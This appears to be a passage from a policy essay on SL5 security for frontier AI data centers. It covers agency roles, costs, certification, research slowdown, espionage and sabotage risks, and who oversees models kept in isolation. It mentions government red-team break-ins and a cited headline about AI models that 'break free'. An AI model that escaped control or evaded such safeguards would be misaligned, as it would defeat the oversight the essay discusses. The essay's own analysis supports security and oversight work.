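| Develop safer code and tamper-resistant hardware | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation |
| Trace where AI hardware and software come from | The Commerce Department |
| Design better screening for staff | CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency |
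| Build a pilot facility, then a full-scale one | The Defense or Energy Department |
| Attack important AI systems every three months to test them | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |

The pilot facility would run models for government customers but not train them. In an emergency, it could also house a model that its developer discovered, after training, was too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data center. The full-scale facility would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and operate it in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

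Two to three years seems realistic for the pilot, especially if it resembles RAND's simpler facility. It is optimistic for a full-scale training center, since the chip features alone take years to develop. However, Nevo expects each measure to be useful even if the rest of the program is unfinished. The quarterly tests, for example, could begin on the developers' existing data centers. The government's testers could use zero-days and physical break-ins, which few commercial security firms could match.

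*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues for presidential action and says that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Going through the president is faster because he can tell agencies to share intelligence, speed up clearances or test a company's defenses without waiting for a new law. But he can't spend tens of billions of dollars on a data center unless Congress provides the money.

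President Trump has already given one such instruction in a June 2026 memo, which directs national security agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The memo gives the agencies a reason to begin work like Nevo's, but they also need staff and a budget for it.

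Federal land could make construction easier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) noted that an executive order of January 2025 had opened federal sites to AI data centers. The Trump administration replaced that order in July 2025 but kept the idea, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge. Such sites have plenty of land, armed guards and neighbors with experience protecting secrets. These advantages help against break-ins but don't secure the computers, so a commercial data center on federal land isn't automatically an SL5 facility.

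Remote sites are also hard to staff. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, warned that it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert. The draft would let them stay in San Francisco and work in a protected office, connected to the data center through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. But it leaves open whether such a long connection can withstand a leading state.

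### Who would pay and who would test

The draft doesn't estimate what SL5 would cost a developer, but delay could be a large part of the cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. If shielding and vetting delayed the opening by six months, the loss might be around $250 million, on top of the cost of the work.

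This also suggests how the government could make SL5 worthwhile without paying for it directly. Thiergart proposed giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reached a certain security level. Carnegie found that getting power quickly matters more to a data center's returns than energy prices or tax breaks, so a faster connection to the grid might be a better reward. The government would have to withdraw that reward from companies that later let their security lapse, which is hard once a data center is running.

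It is less clear who should decide whether a facility is secure enough. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building. The authors themselves ask whether this means much compared with government approval. RAND has outlined four ways to run such a system:

- The government sets mandatory standards for the developers of high-risk models.
- The government approves developers that want to sell to federal agencies.
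- An industry group certifies its members.
- Companies regulate themselves, with intelligence and technical help from the government.

The government would have to do at least some of the testing for SL5, because only intelligence agencies can imitate the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. An industry group would be better suited to the lower levels, where ordinary security firms have the necessary skills. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and moves in phases toward protection against states. A shared standard would also help companies prove their security to insurers and customers.

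The government's own standards work has so far produced only basic recommendations. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from July 2026, calls for physically isolating systems "sometimes", according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

### The cost to research

Isolation would slow everyday research. Nobody could run new code immediately on machines that hold the weights, because every program would first need testing and a signature. Suppose a researcher fixing a problem in a training run normally tries ten changes a day. If each approval took half a day, she could try only two, and a week's work would take five weeks. She also couldn't download a new software tool or look up an error message on those machines. Even Thiergart, who wants SL5, said that the strict compartmentalization of government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity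 too much, and that government clearances take too long.

The standard reduces this burden by keeping most experiments out of the weight enclaves. AI models can write and run experiments elsewhere in the isolated network, in confined environments where the code doesn't need full human review. The remaining burden falls mainly on people who have to work with the weights directly. They include interpretability researchers, so the standard could slow some of a developer's safety research more than its other work.

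Nevo replies that the country can prepare for SL5 without using it right away, and that preparing doesn't slow research. That is true of research speed, but someone still has to pay for buildings that may never go into full use. An unused facility also goes untested, and if a company's engineers have never worked under SL5 rules, six months is a short time to learn them. A developer should therefore keep at least one real project in such a facility from the start.

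### A rival that doesn't wait

Some people in the industry fear that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. The American lead is estimated at 90 days. If SL5 slowed a developer's research by 20 percent, the developer would lose 73 days in a year. A successful theft of its best model might erase the whole lead. By this rough calculation, which counts only the lead, SL5 would be worthwhile only if it lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 81 percentage points. If the slowdown were 5 percent, a reduction of about 20 points would be enough.

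So a developer that cares only about staying ahead has good reason to reject a clumsy version of SL5. That calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, and it leaves out sabotage. Thiergart argued that security would become more important if China caught up, because closely matched rivals have more reason to damage each other's work. If models were speeding up their own development by then, a developer might never make up a few weeks lost to sabotage. This is speculative, but it answers the common objection that guarding a model is pointless once a rival has one just as good.

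Some sabotage wouldn't require getting into the building. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that China makes most of the generators, transformers and other parts that data centers need, and could delay replacements after an attack. Thiergart thinks there isn't time to move that production to the United States, so developers would have to keep spare parts in stock.

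The most practical way to limit the slowdown is to protect only a few models at this level. A developer could keep its strongest unreleased model in a weight enclave and let most of its staff work on weaker ones under ordinary rules. However, the protection largely ends when the company starts selling the model, because customers need a copy connected to the internet, and a thief who can't reach the enclave will target that copy instead. SL5 would therefore be most useful for models a developer doesn't plan to release, and for other models in the months before release.

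### Isolated networks can be breached too

Governments have isolated their most secret networks for decades, and spies have still got in. In 2008, malicious software on a memory stick spread into the American military's classified networks. Isolating a network from the internet doesn't stop someone from carrying in an infected device, and the SL5 plan depends on people carrying drives between buildings. A critic could fairly ask why an AI company would do better than the Pentagon.

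The best protection for the weights is their size. A spy who infected a weight enclave would still have to send terabytes through a very slow connection, or get a drive past at least two vetted people. Many classified secrets are documents of a few pages, which are much easier to take out, and so is a developer's know-how. An SL5 data center therefore protects the weights much better than the ideas behind them.

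### Who controls a model that few people can see

Secrecy on this scale could also give a few people great power. The draft is designed for a model that does research inside a company and may never have a customer. Only a small group of vetted staff could enter the rooms, and hardly anyone outside would know what the model could do. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale facility. A chief executive or a president who controlled such a model could use it against competitors or political opponents, and the measures that kept out spies would also exclude journalists and most of the company's employees. If SL5 became mandatory, smaller developers that couldn't afford it might lose the right to build the strongest models.

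The U.S. government has already shown its power over developers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. In August, lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret* (Tucker, 2026). By mid-October, the federal framework for testing models was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

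Weak security concentrates power too, in the hands of whoever steals the model. Some SL5 controls, such as two-party authorization, would also restrain the people in charge, provided that executives are not exempt. Attestation could let an outside inspector confirm that a facility was running only approved models, without receiving the weights. The inspector would still need the logs to learn what people had asked those models to do.

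*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at major banks and nuclear plants. The national laboratories would help decide how dangerous each kind of model is and what safeguards it needs. Resident examiners would be a much better check than the draft's self-certification, in which a security chief judges his own employer. But if the government owned the building, the examiners would also have to be independent of the agency that ran it, for instance by reporting directly to Congress.
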